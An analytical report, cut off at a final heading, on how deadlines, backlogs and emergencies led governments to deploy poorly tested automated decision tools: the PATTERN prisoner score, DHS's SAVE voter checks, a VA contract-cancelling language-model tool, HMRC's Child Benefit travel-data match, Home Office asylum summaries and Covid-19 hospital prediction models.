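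ProPublica's *Bill Barr Promised to Release Prisoners Threatened by Coronavirus* revealed in May 2020 that the Bureau of Prisons had tightened the risk levels without telling the public. The highest violent score that counted as minimum risk for men fell from 21 in the July 2019 chart to 6 in the new one. Blayne Davis, who was in prison for fraud, scored 7, one point too high. The points for each item had also changed, so a 7 in 2020 was not quite equivalent to a 7 in 2019. The Bureau replied that the July 2019 chart came from an interim report that the department had always said it would update. The department's January 2020 update did not mention the stricter levels.

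By 21 May the Bureau had moved about 3,050 people to home confinement, 1.8% of those under its supervision, though about 20% would have counted as minimum risk under the 2019 chart. PATTERN can't account for the whole gap, because the memorandum also set other conditions, but a stricter boundary must have kept some people from getting priority. The man of 45 in the example would have benefited from the mistake on the forms, but someone with the same record and one fewer course, whose violent score was 7, would not have.

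### What the yearly reviews repaired

The Marshall Project's *How Bill Barr's COVID-19 Prisoner Release Plan Could Favor White People* (2020) warned within days of the memorandum that relying on PATTERN might create racial disparities. The Justice Department had already reported that the score was racially neutral. Its evidence was that the score ranked reoffenders above non-reoffenders about equally well within each racial group. That test can't detect a score that is too high for a whole group. If every Black woman received ten extra points, Black women who reoffended would still outrank those who didn't exactly as often as before.

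The December 2021 review instead compared people from different groups who had the same score. On the general score, about 54% of white women near the boundary between low and medium risk reoffended within three years, compared with about 44% of Black and Hispanic women, so the score overstated the risk for the latter. The violent score understated the risk for Black men, who reoffended at a rate 4 to 5 percentage points higher than white men with equal scores. The reviewers found much the same pattern in the data behind version 1.2, so such a comparison before launch could have shown it.

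| Fault | Reported | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong points and boundary on the forms | January 2021 | 1,745 people to be rescored by 28 February 2021 |
| Wrong weights from faulty code | January 2021 | New version adopted in April 2022 |
| Mistakes in hand scoring | December 2021 | Automatic scoring since August 2021 |
| Different accuracy by race | December 2021 | Still present in the August 2024 review |

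Yearly review was good at finding arithmetic mistakes, but correcting them took longer. In the first version of its January 2021 report, the department promised to reassess all 14,170 people whose level depended on the faulty weights. A corrected version reduced this to the 1,745 people affected by mistakes on the forms, because the Attorney General had not approved new weights. The rest waited until at least April 2022, fifteen months after the department reported the problem.

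The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested the new version on people released in the 2019 financial year and found that it still predicted well. The tool also still overstated the risk of general reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people, although the Attorney General had reduced the effect in 2022 by moving the boundaries between risk levels. More time in 2019 might have exposed these differences without removing them. The reviewers calculated that taking about six points off Black women's general scores would bring them into line with white women's, but that would mean scoring people by race.

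Outside evidence was also slow to arrive. *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023), a journal article published four years after the launch, describes itself as the first external validation of PATTERN, though two of its three authors were the official reviewers. None of this work could help a prisoner whom a faulty form or an unsuitable boundary had kept inside in the spring of 2020. Review after launch can't make up for missing tests if officials use the tool for irreversible decisions before the first review.

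### A citizenship check rebuilt in weeks

Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) service that officials once used mostly to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. It was of little use for checking voter rolls because officials had to pay for each search and needed the person's immigration number, which states don't collect when someone registers to vote.

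In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to citizenship data. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica report that officials then worked to a 30-day deadline to remake SAVE. The new version, released about two months after the order, let states upload whole voter rolls and search by Social Security number. David Jennings, deputy head of the division that runs SAVE, told an activist group in June that "we tested it and deployed it to our users in two weeks". His superior, Brian Broderick, denied that the launch had been reckless or untested, but said the order had greatly shortened the timetable.

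The main weakness was in the records SAVE searched. An immigrant often gets a Social Security number years before becoming a citizen, and the Social Security Administration may still list that person as a non-citizen long after naturalisation. SAVE checks Social Security records first. If they list a voter as a non-citizen, it searches other databases, but it can't always match the voter to the right file. DHS's own records are the most accurate, but SAVE could search them only by immigration number, which voter rolls lack. Audits had already found the Social Security data outdated or incomplete, and voter groups had raised the problem before the launch.

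Errors of this kind fall almost entirely on naturalised citizens, so testing that group would easily reveal errors that a random sample could miss. The DHS agency that runs SAVE also naturalises people. Within two weeks, it could have taken a few hundred recently naturalised citizens, entered only the details that a voter roll contains, and counted how many SAVE identified as non-citizens.

### Flagged voters in Missouri and Texas

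Missouri ran about 6,000 voters it already had some reason to suspect through the tool. In November 2025, before checking the flags, the state sent the results to the counties and told them to temporarily block the flagged voters from voting. Boone County received 74 names. The county clerk, Brianna Lennon, found that one of her own staff had registered the second man on the list at his naturalisation ceremony. The state's revised list in January 2026 had 33 names, so at least 41 of the first 74 flags, or 55%, had been wrong by the state's own later count. In St. Louis County the list fell from 691 names to 133, or by 81%.

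A federal official told Missouri that one voter's result had changed because DHS had obtained passport data since the first search. Those data are more up to date for some people born abroad. DHS had also improved its search methods and sent corrections to at least five states. This is good evidence that the deadline did harm, because a few more months of ordinary work removed many errors. The official expected further improvements to take until about March 2026. Waiting for them would have done little harm, since the next national elections were in November 2026 and the searches had found very few non-citizens.

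Texas uploaded more than 18 million voter records, and SAVE flagged 2,724 voters as possible non-citizens. The secretary of state's office sent the names to counties without reviewing them and told clerks to ask for proof of citizenship and remove anyone who did not reply. In the 97 counties that had checked some flags and gave the reporters data, more than 5% of flagged voters had proved to be citizens. That is a minimum, because officials cannot tell a citizen who ignores the letter from a non-citizen who does. In Denton County, officials had clear answers for 26 of 84 flagged voters. Twelve were citizens, and fourteen had marked on their registration forms that they were not, but staff had registered them anyway. The share of wrong flags there could be from 14%, if the other 58 were all non-citizens, to 83%, if they were all citizens.

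Officials in both states defended the system. A spokesperson for the Texas secretary of state said the office was not an investigative agency. Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said no system was completely accurate. Asked whether it was a problem to suspend voters before checking, he called that a "good point". Broderick said it was up to states to decide how to use the results. DHS receives the flagged names for possible criminal investigation, so a wrong flag can have consequences even in a state that handles its list carefully.

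### Why a small share flagged does not mean few errors

By early 2026, seven states with about 35 million registered voters between them had published results. SAVE had flagged roughly 4,200 people, about 0.01% of those voters. This is good evidence that few non-citizens register to vote, since there would be only 4,200 even if every flag were correct. But the figure doesn't show how many flags are correct, because SAVE could flag very few voters and still be wrong about most of those it flags.

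| Share of flags that are wrong | Citizens wrongly flagged, out of 4,200 flags | As a share of 35 million voters |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 210 | 0.0006% |
| 22% | 924 | 0.0026% |
| 55% | 2,310 | 0.0066% |

The last row uses Boone County's rate, which may not be typical because Missouri chose whom to check. Even at that rate, the system wrongly flags only about one voter in 15,000. An official could truthfully claim that SAVE is right about more than 99.99% of citizens even though most of the people it flags are citizens. This happens whenever a system searches a very large group for something very rare. A test on 3,000 random voters would probably have produced no wrong flags and looked like a success.

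The middle row gives the most recent estimate. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reported in December on an examination of the program that found that 22% of flagged people were US citizens, so the mistakes had continued well past the first weeks. ABC News' *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026) had reported in July that DHS was still pressing states to use SAVE while some state officials complained of faulty data.

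### Veterans' contracts judged by their first pages

The third order, which President Trump issued in February 2025, gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants but did not call for software. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and benefits for military veterans, counts 76,000 contracts, while Sahil Lavingia, the engineer who built its review tool, put the number at 90,000. Lavingia worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk, and had no experience of health care or government. ProPublica reports that he started on 17 March, more than halfway through the 30 days, and finished a first version on his second day, using AI to help write the code.

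Lavingia said that reviewing 90,000 contracts by hand in the time available was impossible. He could not have done it alone, but the department had nearly 500,000 staff. At half an hour each, 76,000 contracts would take 38,000 hours, or about 240 people working full time for a month. Half an hour is short for a complicated contract, but a person could read more of it in that time than the tool did.

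The program gave a general-purpose language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. In a first pass the model extracted details such as the contract's value, and in a second it classified whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. The instructions were to spare direct patient care, but they included little about how a hospital works or which contracts the law requires. ProPublica's separate analysis of the instructions found that the model had marked internet services for cancellation because they were too remote from patients. It had also marked a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, because it found none of the details it was meant to extract from that contract.

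Quick tests would have caught some of this. Sorting the list by value would have shown that the model gave about 1,100 contracts the same value, $34 million, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Running the model on a blank document would have revealed the ceiling-lift fault. Somebody did look at early results, since Lavingia recalled that a colleague had probably found a previous version not aggressive enough. But every instruction that corrected a past mistake was meant to make the model flag more contracts. Nobody seems to have corrected it for flagging contracts it should have spared.

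Lavingia blamed the flaws partly on a lack of time and partly on a lack of proper tools. The second excuse has some merit, since he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. Newer models could have processed far more of each document, but they would still have lacked information about which services the VA could provide for itself during a hiring freeze.

### Contracts flagged and contracts cancelled

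The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025, VA officials said they had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total, including some that had nothing to do with the tool. ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen flagged contracts had been cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. The VA had therefore cancelled between about 24 and 600 of the flagged contracts, or roughly 1% to 30%. Even in the confirmed cases, the flag may not have led to the cancellation, since staff might have chosen the same contracts without it.

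Lavingia said he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, that they corrected the wrong values, and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". Many employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. One employee recalled having only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. Both accounts concern the period before Lavingia's tool, so they make it more plausible, but do not prove, that the review of his list was hurried. The VA has not published how many flags its reviewers rejected, which would be the best single measure of whether the review worked.

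### A recruitment filter at ICE

A similar error may have affected Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency, during a drive to hire thousands of officers quickly in 2025. NBC News reported in January 2026 that an AI tool for sorting applicants wrongly classed many recruits as experienced police officers, which put them on a shorter training course. The tool apparently picked out the word "officer" in their résumés, even in job titles such as "compliance officer". NBC relied on unnamed officials and did not establish what testing ICE had done, so its report is weak evidence that the hiring drive caused the mistake.

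## Backlogs and staff shortages in tax, immigration and appeals offices

A backlog is the undecided cases an office holds beyond the number it normally has in hand. It grows whenever cases arrive faster than staff can decide them, and unlike a deadline, it can put pressure on an office for years.

### Why testing and casework need the same people

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a backlog can grow faster than an agency can hire. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their usual number of claims. One state thought it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42%. For much of 2020, over a third of applicants nationally waited more than a month for benefits.

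Software is an obvious response to a backlog, but someone has to check its answers, and in complicated casework only experienced staff know what the right answers are. They also clear the most cases and train new recruits. Suppose an office has 40 experienced officers who each decide five cases a day, just enough to keep up with 200 new cases a day. If four of them spend twelve weeks testing a new tool, the queue grows by 1,200 cases. If the tool then cuts the time per case by a fifth, the full team can decide 250 cases a day and clear the extra 1,200 in about five weeks. The test is worth doing, but a manager who has to report the size of the queue every month sees it grow before it shrinks.

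Such a manager may also mistake a shorter queue for proof that the tool works. Ho and colleagues mention a state agency that claimed its system had taught itself all the eligibility rules and eliminated a huge backlog in a month. Eliminating the backlog shows only that the system was fast, since an office could clear any queue overnight by refusing everyone.

### HMRC's Child Benefit pilot

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but they may not have to confirm anything until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years. In 2021 HMRC began talks with the Home Office, the interior ministry, about using travel records to find these families. The data match counts as an automated decision system because it determined whose cases HMRC staff looked at, even though staff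 opened each enquiry and suspended each payment.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In a pilot between March and December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants' records. The Home Office compared them with a year of airline data and identified 4,262 people who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

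HMRC knew that these data could not prove where anyone lived. The data record what passengers tell an airline before travelling, so a cancelled holiday can look like a departure, and someone who flies out and takes the ferry home can look like an emigrant. Experienced compliance officers therefore looked for signs of a continuing UK job in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages. This took judgement, because pensions also go through PAYE and a company director may draw a British salary while living abroad. The check removed 527 people, or 12% of the matches, and simpler checks removed another 79.

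HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants at once and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments and that a full programme would save about £14 for every £1 spent.

The other 39%, or 1,411 claimants, were entitled to the money that HMRC had stopped. HMRC expected a "small additional" burden on such people and took the high rate of ineligibility as support for suspending payments immediately. The 61% counted as ineligible may include some eligible people, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal.

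### Three changes before the rollout

HMRC had planned to staff the full programme with experienced compliance staff from its tax credits teams. When their arrival was delayed, it used temporary staff and judged the PAYE check too complicated for them. At a workshop in May 2025, operations, analysis and policy staff moved the check to the end of the process, so a parent with a steady job in the UK would lose the payments before HMRC looked for evidence of that job.

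The same workshop replaced the form for people who had travelled to most European countries. HMRC wanted more detail to apply the rules on Britain's withdrawal from the European Union, so the new form had 73 questions instead of 14. Nobody tested it on claimants. HMRC could not tell the auditors how many people received it, but believes they were the majority.

Nobody decided to make the third change. The Home Office searched the previous 12 months in the pilot but five years in the rollout, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started. Its staff had been watching the share of records that produced a match, which stayed about the same. That is surprising, since five years should contain more long absences than one, but it shows that staff can miss a change in the data if they watch only one overall figure. They would have seen the difference if they had listed the dates of a few dozen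 absences. The longer period also meant that the search could pick out parents for an absence that had ended before their child was born.

The system HMRC launched therefore differed from the one it had tested, and the people who approved the launch did not know. A cross-government board cleared the wider use of the data in July 2025, two months after the workshop. HMRC did not tell the board about the changes because it considered its internal procedures outside the board's remit. The board later told the auditors that it would expect to hear about such major changes. According to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*, HMRC had assessed the risk of such errors as "remote" and "tolerable" before the launch.

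### What happened to 23,794 families

HMRC started small in August 2025, opening between 200 and 430 enquiries a week, which might have served as a staged rollout if it had waited for the results. But claimants had a month to reply, and the auditors' weekly figures imply that HMRC had closed only about 240 of its first 2,000 enquiries when it began to expand in mid-September. It opened more than 22,000 enquiries over the next seven weeks. The busiest week, with 5,240 new enquiries, began on 20 October, after a rise in calls had alerted HMRC to the problem.

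HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, by which time it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. To compare the results fairly with the pilot's, the National Audit Office counted everyone whose match HMRC had investigated, including those the PAYE check cleared.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
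| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the pilot, HMRC ran the PAYE check before suspending payments, so the 527 people it cleared never knew about it. In the rollout, HMRC suspended payments first, then cleared 5,327 people in October and November with a simplified check that favoured claimants. At the pilot's rate, the original check would have cleared about 3,000 people, so running it before the suspensions would probably have spared between 3,000 and 5,300 families. At least 8,800 eligible families would still have had their payments suspended, as 1,411 did in the pilot. Moving the check made the harm considerably worse, but most of the harm came from suspending payments before asking any questions, which HMRC had tried in the pilot and approved.

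Moving the check also can't explain why the share of ineligible claimants fell from 54% to 38%, because both columns of the table include the people the check cleared. HMRC attributes the fall to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents, from the autumn. The auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of proof. If so, some of the people confirmed as eligible may have been ineligible. The longer search may also have contributed by bringing in families who had been abroad years earlier and had since returned.

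Northern Ireland had the worst results. Many people there fly out of Belfast but return through Dublin, crossing a land border where nobody records them. HMRC opened enquiries on 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and found that 744 (90%) were eligible. Dunton (2026) reports in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* that a senior HMRC official blamed the size of the pilot, which had probably covered only about 140 cases there. But 140 cases are enough to distinguish an error rate near 90% from the average of 46%. If the pilot had the same fault, HMRC probably missed it because nobody looked at Northern Ireland separately, though the PAYE check may have hidden part of it.

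### Why the figures for eligible families differ

In January 2026 HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that HMRC had restored payments to 17,048 of the families, or 71%, by the end of December. The auditors' figure for April was 59%, although HMRC had closed thousands more cases by then.

| Date of count | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025, first version | 17,048 | 1,109 | About 5,600 |
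| End of December 2025, corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| April 2026, auditors | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

Most of the difference seems to come from a counting mistake. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises a letter in which Marks explained that the early figures had wrongly included people HMRC had screened out before opening an enquiry. The corrected December count, which Marks (2026) gave in a September letter to the Treasury Committee, is about 4,200 lower.

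Timing also distorted the early reports, because eligible families wanted their money back and replied quickly, while people who had left the country often didn't reply at all. Only 8% of the cases HMRC had closed by the end of December were ineligible, but by July the share was 39%. The National Audit Office says in its press summary that HMRC suspended payments to "over 8000" eligible claimants. That figure appears to leave out the 5,327 claimants cleared by the PAYE check, who had also lost their payments.

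### Staffing, governance and the relaunch

The auditors blame the failures on staffing and governance and do not cite a deadline as a cause. No senior official was responsible for the programme, working-level staff made the main decisions, and nobody formally assessed the risk of moving the check. HMRC had no queue of waiting claimants, so this was a staff shortage without a backlog. HMRC had assumed savings of about £128 million in the first year, and the Treasury had paid for extra staff from April 2025, which may have made a later start unattractive. But the audit contains no evidence that anyone launched early for that reason.

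However, HMRC could have waited, because the experienced staff were only delayed. It originally estimated that payments to people who had left the UK cost between £10 million and £30 million a year, so a three-month delay would have cost roughly £2.5 million to £7.5 million. It could also have trained the temporary staff, as it did within weeks once the complaints began. The National Audit Office recommends that if HMRC can't find the staff a programme was designed for, it should reassess the risks, costs and benefits before deciding whether to go ahead.

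HMRC relaunched the programme in March 2026 with a limit of 50 new enquiries a week. It put the PAYE check back at the start, added ferry and rail records, and excluded people who had travelled from Northern Ireland to Ireland. A separate team checked every case, and staff phoned claimants to ask whether they had understood the letters. Most importantly, families now had a month to reply before HMRC suspended payments, so an eligible family that was wrongly matched would usually have to complete some paperwork but would not lose income.

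The limit rose to 100 a week in late April, and by 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries. It had closed about 650, nearly half of which involved ineligible claimants. If ineligible cases again take longer to close, their final share will be higher. Marks expects the programme to save less than the £350 million forecast in 2024, and HMRC is considering a longer search period to recover some of the shortfall. HMRC once made this change by accident, and says that if it does so deliberately it would exclude absences that ended before a claim began.

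### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office has a backlog of people waiting for asylum decisions. EIN's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published* describes the borders inspector's finding that asylum decision-making had declined to an "unacceptable level" as the department cleared this backlog. Caseworkers spend much of their time reading interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, and looking up conditions in the applicant's country. The department now uses a language model for both tasks, with one tool that summarises the transcript and another that answers questions about country policy documents.

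The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots run between May and December 2024, each with a comparison group.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
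| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The department used a comparison group, which many agencies don't, and this makes the time savings fairly credible. But caseworkers recorded their own times, and the department chose offices that were available rather than typical. In a small sample of decisions, quality reviewers approved similar proportions with and without the tools. This shows at most that the tools did not make decisions worse than ordinary practice, which is less reassuring if ordinary practice was poor.

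The main weakness was that the pilot included a safeguard the finished system would lack. Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the findings on decision quality apply to summaries an expert had already approved. The 23-minute saving counted caseworkers' time but not the specialists'. If each check took ten minutes, for example, checking would use up over 40% of the saving.

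The pilot was also too small to test fully whether outcomes changed for particular groups of applicants. The researchers asked caseworkers whether they over-relied on the summaries, and they said they did not, but the researchers did not measure this. They recorded how long people spent on a transcript but not how thoroughly they read it. The often-quoted finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries comes from a survey with 26 replies, so it represents about six people. The Home Office acknowledged many of these limits and recommended fixing the known faults before a full rollout, monitoring closely at first and doing a larger evaluation afterwards.

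### From pilot to every asylum caseworker

All asylum caseworkers got the policy search tool in July 2025 and the summaries on 27 April 2026. A week before the summaries launched, the minister, Alex Norris, answered an MP's question about accuracy by citing only the 2024 pilot (*Asylum*, 2026). He added that the Cabinet Office's evaluation specialists had agreed the pilot's methods. In another answer, published the day after the launch, Norris said the arrangements for monitoring the summaries were still "being set out".

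Specialists then checked 203 summaries between April and July. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tools, estimates in its investigation *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that this was 0.3% of the total. The first reviewers failed 45 of the 203, or 22%. Reviewers in a second round examined 56 doubtful summaries and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample. If the 203 were selected at random, the 15% result would put the true failure rate between about 10% and 20%, so it may be only slightly worse than the pilot's 9%.

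The pilot and the current reviews also used different standards. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, found that reviewers now fail a summary if it is factually inconsistent or no use for getting to know the case. They score the omission of important facts separately, but can't fail a summary for a low score on this measure. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries with missing information, so the pilot's standard might well have failed more of the 203. Omissions are also the hardest fault for caseworkers to notice. A feedback inbox received seven reports in four months, which would be a large undercount if even one summary in a hundred was faulty.

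The policy search tool gets less scrutiny. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) criticises the department for relying on the feedback inbox, which it set up only after launching the tool. Experts were still testing the tool in spring 2026, but by August a minister had confirmed that testing had ended.

It is also unclear whether the tools have shortened the queue. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the campaigners' calculation that monthly first decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. Staffing, policy or the mix of cases could explain the fall, so it isn't evidence that the summaries slowed the work. But the number of decisions has not yet risen, despite the 23 minutes saved in the pilot.

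The backlog plausibly explains why the Home Office adopted the tools, but it doesn't explain the thin testing well, because eighteen months passed between the end of the summary pilot and the launch, long enough for a larger trial on unfiltered summaries. A shortage of specialists to read the summaries may have been the obstacle, though no public document confirms it. The Home Office says that caseworkers must read all the evidence and that the tools don't decide claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the department has promised updated evaluations, and the borders inspector has asked the campaigners for information while choosing topics for next year's inspections.

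### Invented job duties in a Canadian refusal

A Canadian case shows how an error in a supporting document can decide an application. Policy Options, a Canadian public affairs magazine, reports that the immigration department refused a woman permanent residence because her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. Generative AI had produced an incorrect list of her duties. The department has acknowledged using the software in the refusal. Its stated policy is that such tools summarise and produce documents but do not refuse applications or recommend refusal, and it rates this use as low risk. That rating makes sense only if the officer checks the document against the application. In this case, the officer evidently either did not check or missed the error.

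The magazine uses this refusal to argue against cost-cutting, citing the Canadian government's plan to remove 28,000 jobs by 2029. But its account does not link the refusal to a backlog, or show that the officer was short of time or that anyone had shortened a test. The case is good evidence that human review can fail, but it does not show what effect urgency has.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

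Nevada had a backlog and still delayed its AI tool. Four years after the pandemic began, the state's employment agency had more than 10,000 unresolved appeals over unemployment benefits, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The agency could not easily solve this by hiring. Its chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, explained in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that the work needs referees who know both state and federal law, and that the state has a limited number of them.

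The agency turned to Google for a system that reads the transcript of an appeal hearing and drafts a ruling. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described it in 2024 as the first of its kind in the country, and the state planned to launch it within months. Officials had spent several months testing it on cases of varying complexity before the state signed a $1 million contract, according to Fortune (2024).

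The launch took much longer than planned. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that the agency was only then rolling the system out, because its accuracy had been lower than officials wanted. By then the total cost had reached $2.6 million, according to Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). The agency held the tool back even though people were waiting for money, which is evidence that a backlog need not lower the bar for testing. Appeals continued under the old procedure in the meantime, so the delay only postponed an improvement.

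A referee must verify each draft before it becomes a ruling. Nevada argues, in a description published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state technology chiefs, that the tool takes over laborious review and frees referees for legal analysis. Critics fear that referees will only glance at the drafts, and some lawmakers also have doubts about transparency and consent. The backlog makes the first worry more serious, because the tool saves time only if referees spend less time on each case. The agency could measure how well referees check the drafts by putting deliberate mistakes into a few dozen drafts of closed cases and counting how many they catch. This test would take referees away from live appeals for a few days.

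## Hospital prediction and triage tools in the Covid-19 pandemic

In an emergency, delay does harm from the first day, pressure comes suddenly, and there are few records of the new situation. A backlog usually has only the first of these features. When Covid-19 patients began to fill hospitals in early 2020, doctors wanted to know which of them would soon need intensive care. Developers had built every available tool either before the disease existed or using data from a few weeks of cases.

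### How a new disease can break a prediction model

Testers validate a prediction model by comparing its predictions with what happened to patients. Discrimination is how well the model separates patients who deteriorate from those who don't. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is how often the model ranks a patient who deteriorated above one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. PATTERN, the risk score for federal prisoners, reached about 0.80 for men. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the actual rates. If a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk each, about ten of them should deteriorate. Halving every prediction of a well-calibrated model would make the risks too low but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order.

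A new disease can make a model's risk estimates wrong even if the model still ranks patients correctly. In a comparison at the University of Michigan, *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports that patients deteriorated in 20.6% of Covid-19 hospital stays, against 4.21% of other stays. Suppose only this rate changed, and scores were distributed as before both among patients who deteriorated and among those who did not. By Bayes' rule, the odds of deterioration at any given score rise by a factor of (0.206/0.794) ÷ (0.0421/0.9579), or about 5.9. A score that used to mean a 10% risk (odds of 1 to 9) would now mean a risk of about 40% (odds of 5.9 to 9). A doctor who relied on the old figure could send home a patient at high risk.

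The ranking can also fail if the new disease kills different kinds of people than earlier diseases did. External validation can detect both problems, but a poor result doesn't show whether the disease or the model caused it. To help separate the two, *Implementation of the COVID-19 Vulnerability Index Across an International Network* took an index built without any Covid-19 data and tested it on two groups, one with Covid-19 and one resembling the patients in the original data. If the index did badly only in the Covid-19 group, the new disease would be the likely cause.

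### What reviewers found in the published models

The largest assessment of Covid-19 models is *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a review that Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) updated for two years. They judged each model's risk of bias using a standard checklist that covers the choice of patients, the predictors, the definition of the outcome and the statistical analysis. A model with a high risk of bias would probably do worse in practice than its developers reported, but it may still be useful.

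| | First update | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Last search | 7 April 2020 | 17 February 2021 |
| Models assessed | 66 | 606 |
| Low risk of bias | 0 | 29 |
| Unclear or high risk of bias | 66 | 577 |

The final version covered 731 models. The table excludes 125 for diagnosing Covid-19, because laboratory tests had become widely available. Of the remaining 606, 225 are new tests of existing models and 381 are new models, only seven of which had a low risk of bias.

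Small samples were the most common fault. Half of the new models used data on no more than 414 patients, and typically about 74 of those had the outcome being predicted. With so few cases, a model can fit chance patterns that won't recur in other patients. Only 26% of the assessments included a calibration graph, and 16% had no validation, not even on held-back data from the same hospital.

Some researchers also dropped patients who had neither recovered nor died by the end of the study. Suppose a hospital has admitted 100 patients, of whom 20 have died, 30 have gone home and 50 are still on the wards. Dropping the 50 gives a death rate of 40%. If only five of them later die, the true rate is 25%.

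The emergency explains the small samples of early 2020 fairly well, but not all the other faults. About a quarter of the assessments were sound except for the statistical analysis, and Wynants and colleagues thought a better analysis could have avoided these problems. Such an analysis might have taken only days or weeks, although the analysis category includes sample size, which better statistics can't increase. The review also didn't compare these models with models from before the pandemic, so it can't show how much worse the emergency made the work.

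The reviewers identified eight models with adequate performance and a low risk of bias in at least one study, but wanted further tests before hospitals relied on any of them. Gupta, Harrison and colleagues (2021) showed that large-scale testing was possible within the first year of the pandemic. In *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model for adults hospitalised*, they used data on 74,944 patients from 260 British hospitals to develop one of the eight models and test it by region.

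Models that used chest X-rays and CT scans did worse. Another systematic review covered papers from January to October 2020. Of the 320 papers that received a full-text review, 62 were documented well enough to assess in detail, and the review found that none of their models was of potential clinical use. Sixteen of the 62 papers used a collection of X-rays from children aged one to five as their examples of other pneumonias. A model trained on those X-rays and on scans of adults with Covid-19 could score well just by distinguishing adults from children.

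External validation doesn't always expose this kind of shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that the external test images may contain the same misleading clue, so a model can pass without detecting the disease. Testers also need to check how the hospitals collected the images and which features the model relies on.

### Which models reached patients

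A bad model published in a journal does no harm until someone uses it. About 160 of the 381 new models came in a form ready for clinical use, such as a web calculator, but that doesn't show how many doctors used them. Some hospitals also used models with no scientific publication, which a review of published work can't assess.

Center for Health Journalism's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* reports that 12 of the 26 hospitals that answered its questions had used machine learning or automated decision systems in their pandemic response. Some had built tools to predict who would test positive when swabs were scarce, or to choose whom to contact first about antibody treatment. Twenty-six replies are too few for a national estimate, and the larger hospitals and academic centres used such tools more often. One of the most widely used products predated the pandemic.

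### The Epic Deterioration Index

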